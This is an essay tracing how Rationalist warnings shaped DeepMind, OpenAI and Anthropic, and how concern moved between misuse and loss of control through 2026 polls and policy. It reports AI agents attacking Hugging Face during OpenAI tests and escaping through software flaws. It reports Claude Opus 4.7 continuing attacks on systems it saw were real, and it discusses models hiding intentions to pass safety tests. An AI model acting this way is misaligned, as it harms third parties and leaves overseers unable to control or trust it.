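DeepMind's founders met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through Yudkowsky. Shane Legg, one of the three founders, had popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning a machine that can do anything a brain can do. He already knew Yudkowsky's circle, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch had given his doctoral thesis a $10,000 prize. In 2010 he and Demis Hassabis went to America to look for money. Legg brought Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who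 introduced them to Thiel. The story comes from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, as retold by millicosm in *Book Review*.

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) also reports that Yudkowsky made the introduction. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million. How much the introduction mattered is less clear. Hassabis told the reporters that he had prepared for his meeting with Thiel for a year and planned to win him over by talking about chess. He was determined enough that he would probably have found another way to meet Thiel.

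He would have had few other places to look for investors, though. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about the same biography, Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because the idea was so unfashionable, and he stopped investing by late 2012 because AI had become too expensive and mainstream. Tallinn's fund bought shares in later rounds and came to own about 1 per cent of the company.

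Musk invested in DeepMind before he helped found OpenAI. In about 2012 he told DeepMind's Hassabis over lunch that he planned to colonise Mars so that humanity could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk hadn't thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. Then Google bought the company for $650 million, and Musk lost what influence he had. In July 2015 he quarrelled about AI with Google's Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and they founded OpenAI before the end of the year. Metz and colleagues attribute its founding to Musk's fear of Page's optimism and his anger at losing DeepMind.

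In a February 2023 tweet reproduced in Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky was then publicly warning that companies like OpenAI would kill everyone, so Altman was at least partly teasing an opponent.

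Reporters have confirmed the part about DeepMind. The part about OpenAI rests mostly on Altman's own statement, and articles that quote it, such as Alton's *The end is nigh* in The Spectator, are not separate evidence. Yudkowsky's indirect influence is easier to show, since Altman had read Bostrom and consulted Muehlhauser in the year he co-founded the company. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman told Bloomberg AGI was so far outside the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to him about it, though the Rationalists had by then been discussing it openly for more than a decade.

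Amodei, who had ties to effective altruism, thought that a deal with Microsoft was making OpenAI too commercial. He and others tried and failed to have Altman removed, and in 2021 a group of about 15 left OpenAI to found Anthropic and build AI under tighter controls. Anthropic was the third AI company founded by people who feared AI, and each time the founders thought they could be trusted with it more than whoever was ahead.

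### Whether the warnings sped up AI

Yudkowsky has written that the launch of OpenAI ruined humanity's chances of survival, and that nothing else its founders did matters much by comparison. If he is right, his own work may have helped bring about what he feared. An ambitious reader who is warned that a machine could take over the world can also conclude that the machine is possible and would be worth having.

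henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, extends the charge to effective altruists in general, and lists several ways in which they helped:

- A small group of them recognised early that language models improve predictably as developers add computing power. This made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one.
- Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when many of his colleagues doubted it would work or preferred to go more gradually.
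- Amodei and another early effective altruist helped to invent the training on human ratings that turns a language model into a useful assistant.
- Anthropic became one more competitor in the race.

henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway. The best evidence for that view is the work that owed nothing to the Rationalists. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto trained a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier programs had. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind all bid to hire the three of them, and Google won at $44 million. Google's own researchers later invented the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. With this much money and talent in the field, somebody would have built large language models eventually.

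People influenced by the warnings probably brought large language models forward, perhaps by a year or more, though such models would probably have been built eventually without them. The companies with the most researchers were not rushing to do what Amodei did. DeepMind underestimated the value of scale in about 2019, and Google hurried out its own chatbot only after OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

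Whether an earlier start was harmful depends on what limits AI progress. If superintelligence requires a certain amount of computing power, which chipmakers will reach in a particular year whatever anyone does, then building language models early does not bring it closer and gives people more time to study weaker systems. If it instead requires a series of discoveries, each of which takes years and builds on the one before, then making one of them early brings superintelligence closer and leaves less time to prepare. Both probably matter, but the growth in spending since ChatGPT makes the first possibility less reassuring, because investors who had seen what language models could do paid for far more chips.

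Others defend the founders by arguing that somebody was going to lead the field, and that people who worried about the danger were a better choice than a company that had never thought about it. Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind's third founder, sees no contradiction in fearing a technology and building it, since the aim is to reduce the harm and keep the benefits. DeepMind's history is discouraging for this defence, because the founders' good intentions did not last after Google bought the company. They had made Google promise an independent board to oversee their most powerful technology, and had turned down a bigger payout from Facebook, which would not agree to their conditions. The ethics board first met in August 2015. millicosm calls the plan a complete failure, since no such board exists today and Google sells military technology to the government.

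### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within about a year 100 million people were using it every week. People who wanted to judge the warnings about AI could now talk to the kind of machine they had previously had to imagine. OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, and four public warnings appeared in the next eleven weeks.

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. No leading laboratory stopped, and Musk was setting up a new AI company, xAI, that month.

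Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, because he thought it asked for too little. A week later, in Time, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that countries that joined the ban should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Critics read this as a call for violence. Yudkowsky meant that states should enforce a treaty, as they might enforce one on nuclear weapons, but he also wrote that they should accept some risk of nuclear war to do so. The article brought his argument to people who had never heard of LessWrong, and a reporter asked about it at a White House press briefing.

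On 1 May The New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that repeated the early warnings. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who headed the three companies that had grown out of those warnings.

| Appeal | What it asked for | Danger it named |
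| --- | --- | --- |
| Open letter, January 2015 | Research to make AI robust and beneficial | Unspecified "pitfalls" |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control of civilisation |
| Yudkowsky in Time, March 2023 | An indefinite worldwide ban, enforced by military action if necessary | The death of everyone on Earth |
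| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | To treat the risk as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Extinction |

The last of these was the easiest to sign because it contained no specific proposals, so an executive who wanted to build AI faster and a professor who wanted to stop could both agree with it. The signatures are good evidence that many leading researchers thought the risk of extinction was worth taking seriously, but not that they accepted Yudkowsky's reasons or shared his near-certainty. In November, governments held a summit on AI safety.

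### What came from elsewhere

Hinton was working on neural networks long before Yudkowsky wrote about AI. The journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hinton when Yudkowsky was about four, as described in Fortune's *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (2026), an excerpt from Wright's book. Hinton changed his mind in 2023 after comparing language models with brains. The models had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but seemed to know far more than any one person, which suggested to him that their way of learning might be better than ours. Identical copies of a model can also learn from different data and then share everything they learn, which people cannot do. He had expected machines cleverer than people to be 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer believed that. None of this came from the institute, but he gave much the same argument as Omohundro and Bostrom for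 why such machines might try to gain control, which is that control helps with almost any goal.

Russell raised the question of AI's consequences on his own, and later drew on the Rationalists for some of the answers and some of his staff. In the first edition of their textbook, published in 1995 when Yudkowsky was a teenager, he and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if AI succeeded. The 2009 edition discusses Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and its advice to design friendliness in from the start. Russell opened a centre for research on AI safety at Berkeley in 2016. Andrew Critch, who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute, recounts in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) that he was Russell's first full-time employee there.

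*AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on Scott Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, argues for a wider independent tradition of concern about AI risk. Newspapers were then presenting the worry as an idea that Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates had come up with against the advice of people who understood AI. Alexander responded with a list of AI researchers who had raised it themselves, some of them leaders in the field. Turing and Good had raised it decades earlier. Most of the public had met the idea in the films *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*.

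Without Yudkowsky, there would therefore probably still have been a public debate about dangerous AI once ChatGPT appeared, and Hinton's resignation would still have made the news. But people would have had less to draw on. By 2023 there were already worked-out arguments about goals, organisations with the staff and money to circulate a letter, and a decade of contacts between those organisations and the heads of the laboratories. None of this came from films, and much of it came from the Rationalists and their donors, along with Bostrom and the effective altruists.

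### The institute turns to the public

In January 2024 the institute announced that in 2023 it had shifted its priorities from research to policy and public communication. Research would continue as its third priority. The institute wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people until researchers understood such systems far better and could keep them out of the wrong hands.

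One reason was that the research had not worked. At the end of 2020, the institute had said that its main line of work since 2017 had largely failed. Meanwhile, AI was advancing much faster than anyone's understanding of how to align it, and the institute's leaders had come to think that human extinction was the likely result if development continued. They did not expect anyone, including themselves, to solve the problem in time.

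The other reason was the response to ChatGPT, the pause letter and the Time article in the spring of 2023. The institute had turned to mathematics when few politicians would have listened, but this response persuaded its leaders that the public might now accept a much blunter message than they had assumed. Later in 2024, the researchers who worked on the mathematical theory of agents left the institute to continue their work elsewhere.

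One of the two reasons for the new strategy is stronger than the other. If alignment is out of reach for now, stopping is the only safe course and somebody has to argue for it. But the institute's own failure is weak evidence that alignment is out of reach. Open Philanthropy's advisers had warned in 2016 that the institute's agenda was unlikely to help with deep learning, so other approaches might do better.

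### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The main product of the new strategy was a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published on 16 September 2025. They argue that if anyone anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares update the argument for trained systems. They say that companies grow these systems rather than design them, and cannot choose what the systems will end up wanting. They compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, which gave people a taste for sweetness, and people then invented sweeteners that contain no energy. In the same way, they argue, a machine that earned high scores for helping people might acquire some preference that went along with helpfulness during training,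 and once powerful enough, it could satisfy that preference better without any people. A story in the middle of the book follows an AI called Sable from its training to the end of humanity.

They propose a treaty that would put computing power under international supervision and ban research into more efficient AI methods. Under the treaty, nobody could privately own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. They set the limit this low because they don't know how much computing power would be enough for a superintelligence.

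The book became a New York Times bestseller, with endorsements from the actor Stephen Fry and the musician Grimes. In The Guardian, David Shariatmadari praised the clarity of the argument but found its conclusions hard to accept. In a hostile review in The Atlantic, Adam Becker accepted that Yudkowsky and Soares were sincere but thought they had failed to make a scientific case. He also thought that talk of doom helps AI companies by making their products sound more powerful than they are. The reviewer for the New Statesman (2025) went further, writing that Yudkowsky is "not a serious person" and that treating him as one harms everybody. The reviewer also pointed out that Thiel, an early funder of the institute, now says that regulating AI hastens the Antichrist.

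Becker's complaint about evidence has some force. The comparison with sweeteners shows that selection can produce unexpected desires, but developers, unlike natural selection, can test and retrain a model before releasing it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the tests will stop being informative just when the system becomes clever enough to be dangerous. The book's certainty depends on this reply, which repeats the old claim that there is only one chance.

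## Misuse or loss of control: how public concern moved

When Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September 2025, many people thought that governments, companies and the public had moved on from the pair's worry about runaway machines to the practical harm that people can do with AI, such as fraud, hacking and building weapons. Much of what happened from 2024 to early 2026 fits that view. But it assumes that misuse and loss of control are easy to tell apart, and some of the most important cases are hard to classify as one or the other.

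### Cases close to the line

Suppose a thief copies the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, then uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. This is misuse, even though the developer can no longer stop the model, because the model is doing what the thief wants and the thief intends the harm. It would be loss of control if the model had copied itself to an outside computer without anyone telling it to. Both can happen in one crime. For example, the thief might tell the model only to get the money, and the model might cut off the city's electricity, without being told to, so that the hospital pays sooner.

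The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are harder to classify. Nobody wanted them to attack another company, so this was not misuse. OpenAI could have stopped them by ending the test, but it did not know what they were doing, so it had temporarily lost control of them.

Anthropic's break-ins, where the instructions wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation, look more like accidents. A model that acts on a false description of its target is not out of control. But if it sees that the target is real and continues anyway, something is wrong with the model as well as the instructions. This is roughly what happened with Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised a real company's systems and kept attacking them.

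The leaders of an AI company could use an obedient system to take over a country by having it run their surveillance, break into their opponents' computers and command their drones. This would be misuse, but it could be as permanent as anything Yudkowsky feared. Coups have usually needed soldiers and clerks, who can refuse to take part. Solving alignment in the narrow sense, so that a system always does what its owners intend, would remove that protection and make this danger worse. Elmore raised a similar concern about the institute's old plan to build a superintelligence and act on everyone's behalf.

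| Case | Does a person intend the harm? | Does the system defy the people running it? | Kind of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A thief uses a stolen model for ransom | Yes | No | Misuse |
| A model copies itself to an outside computer | No | Yes | Loss of control |
| Agents attack a third party during a test | No | Yes | Loss of control, until someone notices |
| A model attacks real targets that its instructions call simulated | No | Only if it can tell they are real | Accident, or partly loss of control |
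| A company seizes power with an obedient system | Yes | No | Misuse |

The cases also show that the harm from either misuse or loss of control can be large or small. Using AI to engineer a plague would be catastrophic misuse, while an AI office assistant that deletes a customer's files and can't be interrupted is a minor loss of control. People who say that attention moved "from extinction to misuse" are comparing the size of one harm with the cause of another.

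### Why the remedies differ

A developer can reduce misuse by choosing its customers. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one user in a million has both the wish and the skill to turn a model into a weapon. If 10 million people use the model, the chance that at least one of them is such a person is

1 − 0.999999^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99995,

which is close to certainty. If the developer admits only 1,000 users, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent, even if it picks them at random.

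Limiting the number of customers does much less to prevent loss of control than to prevent misuse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers, since OpenAI was running them in its own tests. The risk of losing control depends on what the system can do, how many copies are running and how closely people watch them. A company that keeps its strongest model to itself and uses it to build the next one may have solved most of its misuse problem without reducing this risk. It has also concentrated power among fewer people, which makes a coup easier.

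The remedies for misuse and loss of control can conflict. People worried about misuse want a model to refuse harmful requests, while people worried about loss of control want it to let humans correct it or switch it off. Developers try to achieve both by giving some people more authority over the model than others. The model should refuse a customer who asks for a nerve agent, but should not resist when the company shuts it down. This arrangement is sensible as long as the company itself does not misuse the model.

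Laws also work differently in the two cases, because the threat of prison deters some criminals but can't deter a model. It can only make the people who run the model more careful.

Some measures help with both misuse and loss of control. Security around a model's files makes it harder for a thief to take them or for the model to copy itself out. Monitoring can catch a criminal customer or a misbehaving agent, and slower development gives people more time to prepare for either risk. But a government that thinks only about misuse will tend to regulate what companies release, and the events of July happened before any release.

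### Governments turned towards growth

In November 2023, governments held their first AI summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The first day included separate discussions of misuse and loss of control, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned both. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments gave innovation and inclusion as much prominence as safety. Sixteen companies also promised to say in advance which risks they would treat as intolerable.

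By February 2025, when France held the AI Action Summit in Paris, the subject had changed, and the main themes included jobs, culture and AI in the public interest. US Vice-President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. India called its summit in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit and organised it around people, the planet and progress, with "safe and trusted AI" as one of seven working themes. Before both meetings, an international panel led by Yoshua Bengio published a report that covered loss of control as well as misuse, but neither host built its summit around it.

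The summits only weakly support the claim that attention moved to misuse. Loss of control and misuse both became less prominent, and economic growth took up most of the space.

The shift toward misuse is clearer at the government safety institutes. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

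A new name changes the staff's work less than it may seem to. The British institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research five months after it was renamed, and in August 2026 it published the report on its own agents' unauthorised attacks. The word "security" covers both an agent that deceives a stranger and a terrorist who uses a chatbot. The new names are better evidence of what ministers wanted to be seen doing than of what the institutes' researchers feared.

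### What companies can measure

AI companies' most definite commitments concern weapons and hacking. Their safety policies set thresholds of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 policy tracked three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It dropped persuasion, which an earlier version had included. Anthropic set thresholds for weapons and for AI that can do AI research. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to a model for the first time, because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make such a weapon.

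Two of OpenAI's three dangers are mainly about misuse, which partly reflects what companies know how to test. A company can ask virologists to write hard questions and see how many a model answers. To measure the risk of loss of control, it would need to know what the model would do when nobody was checking. A model that hid its intentions would pass the test, which is the problem Yudkowsky raised about a hostile AI imitating a friendly one. Google DeepMind's policy has set levels for reasoning that could help a model evade oversight, but these also measure an ability rather than an inclination.

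Thresholds for hacking are relevant to both misuse and loss of control. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through software flaws, so testing how well a model finds such flaws also gives some indication of how well it could escape.

In June 2026 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Meta's Alexandr Wang signed an open letter that warned of biological weapons made with AI and called for more safeguards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that when its journalists privately ask AI leaders which risk worries them most, almost all describe a pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so the letter is the best evidence that industry leaders turned their attention to misuse. But they could still hold their earlier concerns, and three months later Amodei was publicly asking for a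 slowdown.

Axios also describes a study in which the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 researchers to rank 24 risks from AI. The researchers gave a 12 per cent chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and the same chance for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. These estimates assumed efforts to reduce the risk, and exceeded 20 per cent without such efforts. The study defined a catastrophe as $100 billion of damage or more than a million deaths, so a very bad year of computer crime could qualify without killing anyone. The two categories also overlap, since help with building a biological weapon counts as a dangerous capability, so the results don't show whether the researchers feared misuse or loss of control.

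### What journalists wrote about

In the years around ChatGPT's release, news articles described societal risks from AI far more often than existential ones. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find and summarise the harms described, and 16,312 articles contained at least one. Societal risks appeared in 50.6 per cent of these. The largest parts of that category were economic harm, at about 25 per cent, and the use of AI to deceive or manipulate people, at 18.5 per cent. Existential risks, which included loss of control and misalignment, appeared in 7.24 per cent.

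The categories are rough. When the researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on 1,060 summaries, it scored 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so they reported only the six of twelve categories in which it found at least 70 per cent of the relevant cases. Many of its mistakes were defensible, but it put about 15 per cent of the summaries in a plainly wrong category. The scheme is also a poor match for the distinction between misuse and loss of control, since it counts advice on building a biological weapon as a content safety risk, alongside sexual harassment.

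*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) came closer to separating misuse from loss of control, using different categories and articles from six countries. Malicious actors and misuse appeared in 31 per cent of articles in the United States, the lowest share, and 39 per cent in Australia, the highest. Safety failures and limitations of AI systems appeared most often in Israel, in 21 per cent of articles. GPT-4o was much more reliable here, scoring 0.90.

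Even so, the gap is weaker evidence about the two fears than it seems. The category of safety failures includes chatbots with weak guardrails as well as machines that wipe out humanity. American outlets on the right had the highest share of articles on misuse, 43 per cent, partly because they reported that governments or companies were using AI to spread left-wing views, while outlets on the left covered its use to spread far-right ones. Very few of these articles concerned biological weapons, so most of the misuse in the news differed greatly from the kind that worried the people who signed the June letter.

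Both studies combine nearly three years of coverage, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the Bletchley summit. Articles about misuse outnumbered articles about extinction over the whole period, but the totals cannot show whether coverage shifted from one to the other. The studies also come from the same team and cover the same months, so they are not independent evidence.

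### What researchers said worried them

Extinction was a minority worry among AI researchers too. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries, an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4 per cent named existential risk, 10.6 per cent malicious use, 8.8 per cent misinformation and 7.1 per cent jobs.

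A further 9.9 per cent fell under "misuse", but the team used that word for incorrect or inappropriate use, which need not be malicious. One answer in this category, about a powerful tool in the wrong hands, does seem to describe malicious use. Karanam admits that few respondents explained who would misuse what. Another 4.0 per cent named alignment and control, so up to 7.4 per cent gave an answer close to the institute's concerns. Slightly more researchers named the concentration of power (3.9 per cent) than existential risk.

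An open question measures what comes to mind first. A researcher who thinks that AI has a one in twenty chance of killing everyone may still answer "bias", because bias is already happening and she works on it. When the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers for probabilities in 2023, the median answer for human extinction or something similarly bad was 5 per cent. The two surveys are compatible. Most researchers seem to think that catastrophe is possible but worry more about other problems.

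How people think about responsibility may explain part of this. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied how people make sense of AI, using 371,312 newspaper articles, 1.39 million tweets and 57 interviews with people who work in AI (30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release). One of the main disputes they found is over where AI systems fall between a passive tool and something like a mind.

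Many of the professionals Anthis and colleagues interviewed preferred to blame people or data when something went wrong. One said that the same methods could track dissidents or count whales, and had no moral component. Another had sat on an ethics committee that broke up without agreeing on any standards. He blamed whoever gave the order, while other members were frustrated that they could not treat the AI as a moral agent. People who see AI as a tool will describe nearly every harm as misuse or a mistake, because a tool has no intentions that could conflict with its owner's. Loss of control would not make sense to them unless they changed how they saw AI. This is only a possible explanation, because the study was not designed to rank people's fears and found its participants through LinkedIn.

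### The campaigners' case for changing the subject

Some people who fear extinction from AI have argued for talking to the public about something else. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, written for other campaigners, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) said that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act. They thought such warnings would not work on most people, because reminders of death make people defensive and few people have an intuition for exponential growth or any experience that resembles an AI takeover. They pointed out that searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low despite the statements and summits of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

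An October 2025 study tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last.

This method ranks messages well but does not measure how strong any of them is. Even if everyone found all 18 alarming, one theme would still rank last. Participants also said only which message would make them more likely to act, for instance by signing a petition, and nobody checked whether they acted.

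A bigger difficulty is that people who join a campaign about jobs may not support the measures its organisers want. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday worries will create demand for regulation in general. But a government could respond to a campaign about jobs by paying for retraining, or to a campaign about children by banning chatbots for teenagers. Neither measure would address loss of control, and campaigners who had avoided mentioning it would find it hard to object.

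The paper also offers evidence that the older fear, of losing control of AI, had not faded. It reports that about 60 per cent of people in various polls said they were concerned about this, and that the share was holding steady. Campaigners struggled because people who shared their fear did not act on it.

### September 2026

A resignation brought the older fear back into the headlines. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in the post, which drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

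Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. He had worked at Yudkowsky's institute before joining Anthropic, so in this case the news coverage has a direct link to the early Rationalists.

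People in the field had heard all of this before. Hinton had long put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, and Amodei had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Such figures often combine misuse and loss of control, since "doom" can mean a terrorist's plague as well as a machine that no one can switch off. Hubinger's remark about control was more specific, and his job was to solve the problem. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, so some people took his post for a blunder and others for advertising.

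The number of views is the weakest evidence here. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen, so one person can account for several, and that person may be scrolling past, laughing or furious. The figure shows that X distributed the post very widely, which is evidence of attention but doesn't show whether people believed it.

Days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in favour of slowing down, and Altman and Musk agreed with him. OpenAI had already paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press reported that in late September it again paused work on its most capable models, after its agents had once more gone where they should not have. Three years earlier, no leading laboratory had stopped training in response to the pause letter. The pauses are more telling than signed statements because a company gives up something of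 value when it stops training. Competitors who all call for a slowdown may still each wait for the others to act.

Politicians did not split along the usual party lines. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, proposed a ban on superintelligence, close to what Yudkowsky had asked for in Time in 2023. Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, also called for federal action, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted America to stay ahead of China, and called the warnings a "hoax". He met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. The House of Representatives was in recess until November, so nothing was likely to become law before the elections.

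### What the polls measure

Only one poll in these weeks asked Americans to choose between the two fears and gave the result in figures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about autonomous agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a poll published twelve days earlier, did not force a choice. It found that most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried about people using it to do harm.

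More people worried mainly about misuse, even in the month when loss of control dominated the news. But a third of the public was more worried about loss of control, a large share for the stranger of the two fears, and many of the 52 per cent who were more worried about misuse presumably feared both.

Poll results about extinction vary widely, mainly because the questions differ. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 2,064 people that the firm Public First conducted for Politico a few days after Coxon's post. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers a larger October survey by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos. The table compares both surveys with Quinnipiac's figures and an older poll that SmarterArticles describes.

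| Poll of American adults | Date | What the figure counts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Politico and Public First | September 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or the risk is significant | 37% |
| Politico and Public First | September 2026 | The same, plus those who call the risk moderate | 63% |
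| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos | October 2026 | A high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

A newspaper could use this table to report either that a third of Americans fear extinction or that nearly three-quarters do. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) appeared in the same week as the Politico poll and probably reports it. Its claim of a majority depends on counting people who chose "moderate". Because the wording differs between rows, comparing them can't show whether concern rose or fell.

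On the few questions that pollsters repeated, public opinion seems to have changed much less than news coverage did. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 39 per cent said in September that AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 36 per cent in August. The September sample was 1,277 people, and if the August sample was about as large, a change of up to four points could easily be chance. Yet 69 per cent said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. People were paying more attention to the danger, but most had already believed in it a year earlier, judging by the Yahoo poll.

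Other worries persisted alongside the new attention. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and that about as many said the same of protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told them that his main concern was self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent saw a high risk to jobs and 62 per cent a high risk that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI. The largest share, 73 per cent, saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems. After July, that could mean either a criminal using a chatbot or a chatbot acting without anyone in control of it.

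### Replacement, reframing or a longer list

The evidence that concern about loss of control was replaced comes mostly from governments. They renamed summits and institutes, and said much less about loss of control between the Paris and New Delhi summits. But the summits mainly replaced it with growth, and the change began with political leaders. Eight months after Vance told the Paris summit that he would rather discuss opportunity, the Yahoo poll found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was likely to become too advanced for people to control.

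The campaigners deliberately reframed their message and published their reasons, but this cannot explain much of the change. Their paper appeared in November 2025, after the Paris summit and after both institutes had new names. Journalists had been writing more about jobs, deception and bias than about extinction since at least 2022, without encouragement from people who feared extinction. Events in September 2026 also counted against the campaigners' prediction. A blunt warning of death from AI reached a very large audience, and within two weeks 55 per cent of Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were calling a slowdown a good thing. The warning may have worked because it came from employees and followed real break-ins, which was not true of any test message.

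The evidence best fits the view that the public added new worries about AI to its older worry about loss of control. In April 2026, before any of the summer's break-ins came to light, Chapman University asked 1,221 Americans about their fears and included questions on AI for the first time. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that harm to politics from AI ranked third, at 51.9 per cent, and harm to the economy seventh, at 49.7 per cent. Most people who held these worries in October 2026 also wanted AI to stay under human control.

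People worry about some things more than others, and they act on their biggest worries. In Trippenbach and colleagues' five-country survey of June 2025, the public ranked AI as a whole below war, climate change and unemployment. In the autumn of 2026, the most prominent AI issue in American election campaigns was where to build data centres. The polls from that autumn cover only a few weeks in the United States. Quinnipiac's question, which asked respondents to choose between harmful people and harmful agents, would be the best measure of whether concern is moving if pollsters repeated it every year.

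## Objections to the community and to its influence

After Jacob Coxon's warning spread in September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that he had spent his formative years in Rationalist circles in London, according to the American political site Talking Points Memo. Some readers trusted him less because of this. Critics had argued for years that the people who warn about AI belong to a closed circle, that their ideas have an ugly history and that they distract from harm AI is already doing. Critics have since also objected to violence by people on the edges of the movement. Most of these objections concern the people who make the argument about superintelligence, and only some bear on whether the argument is right.

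### A closed circle

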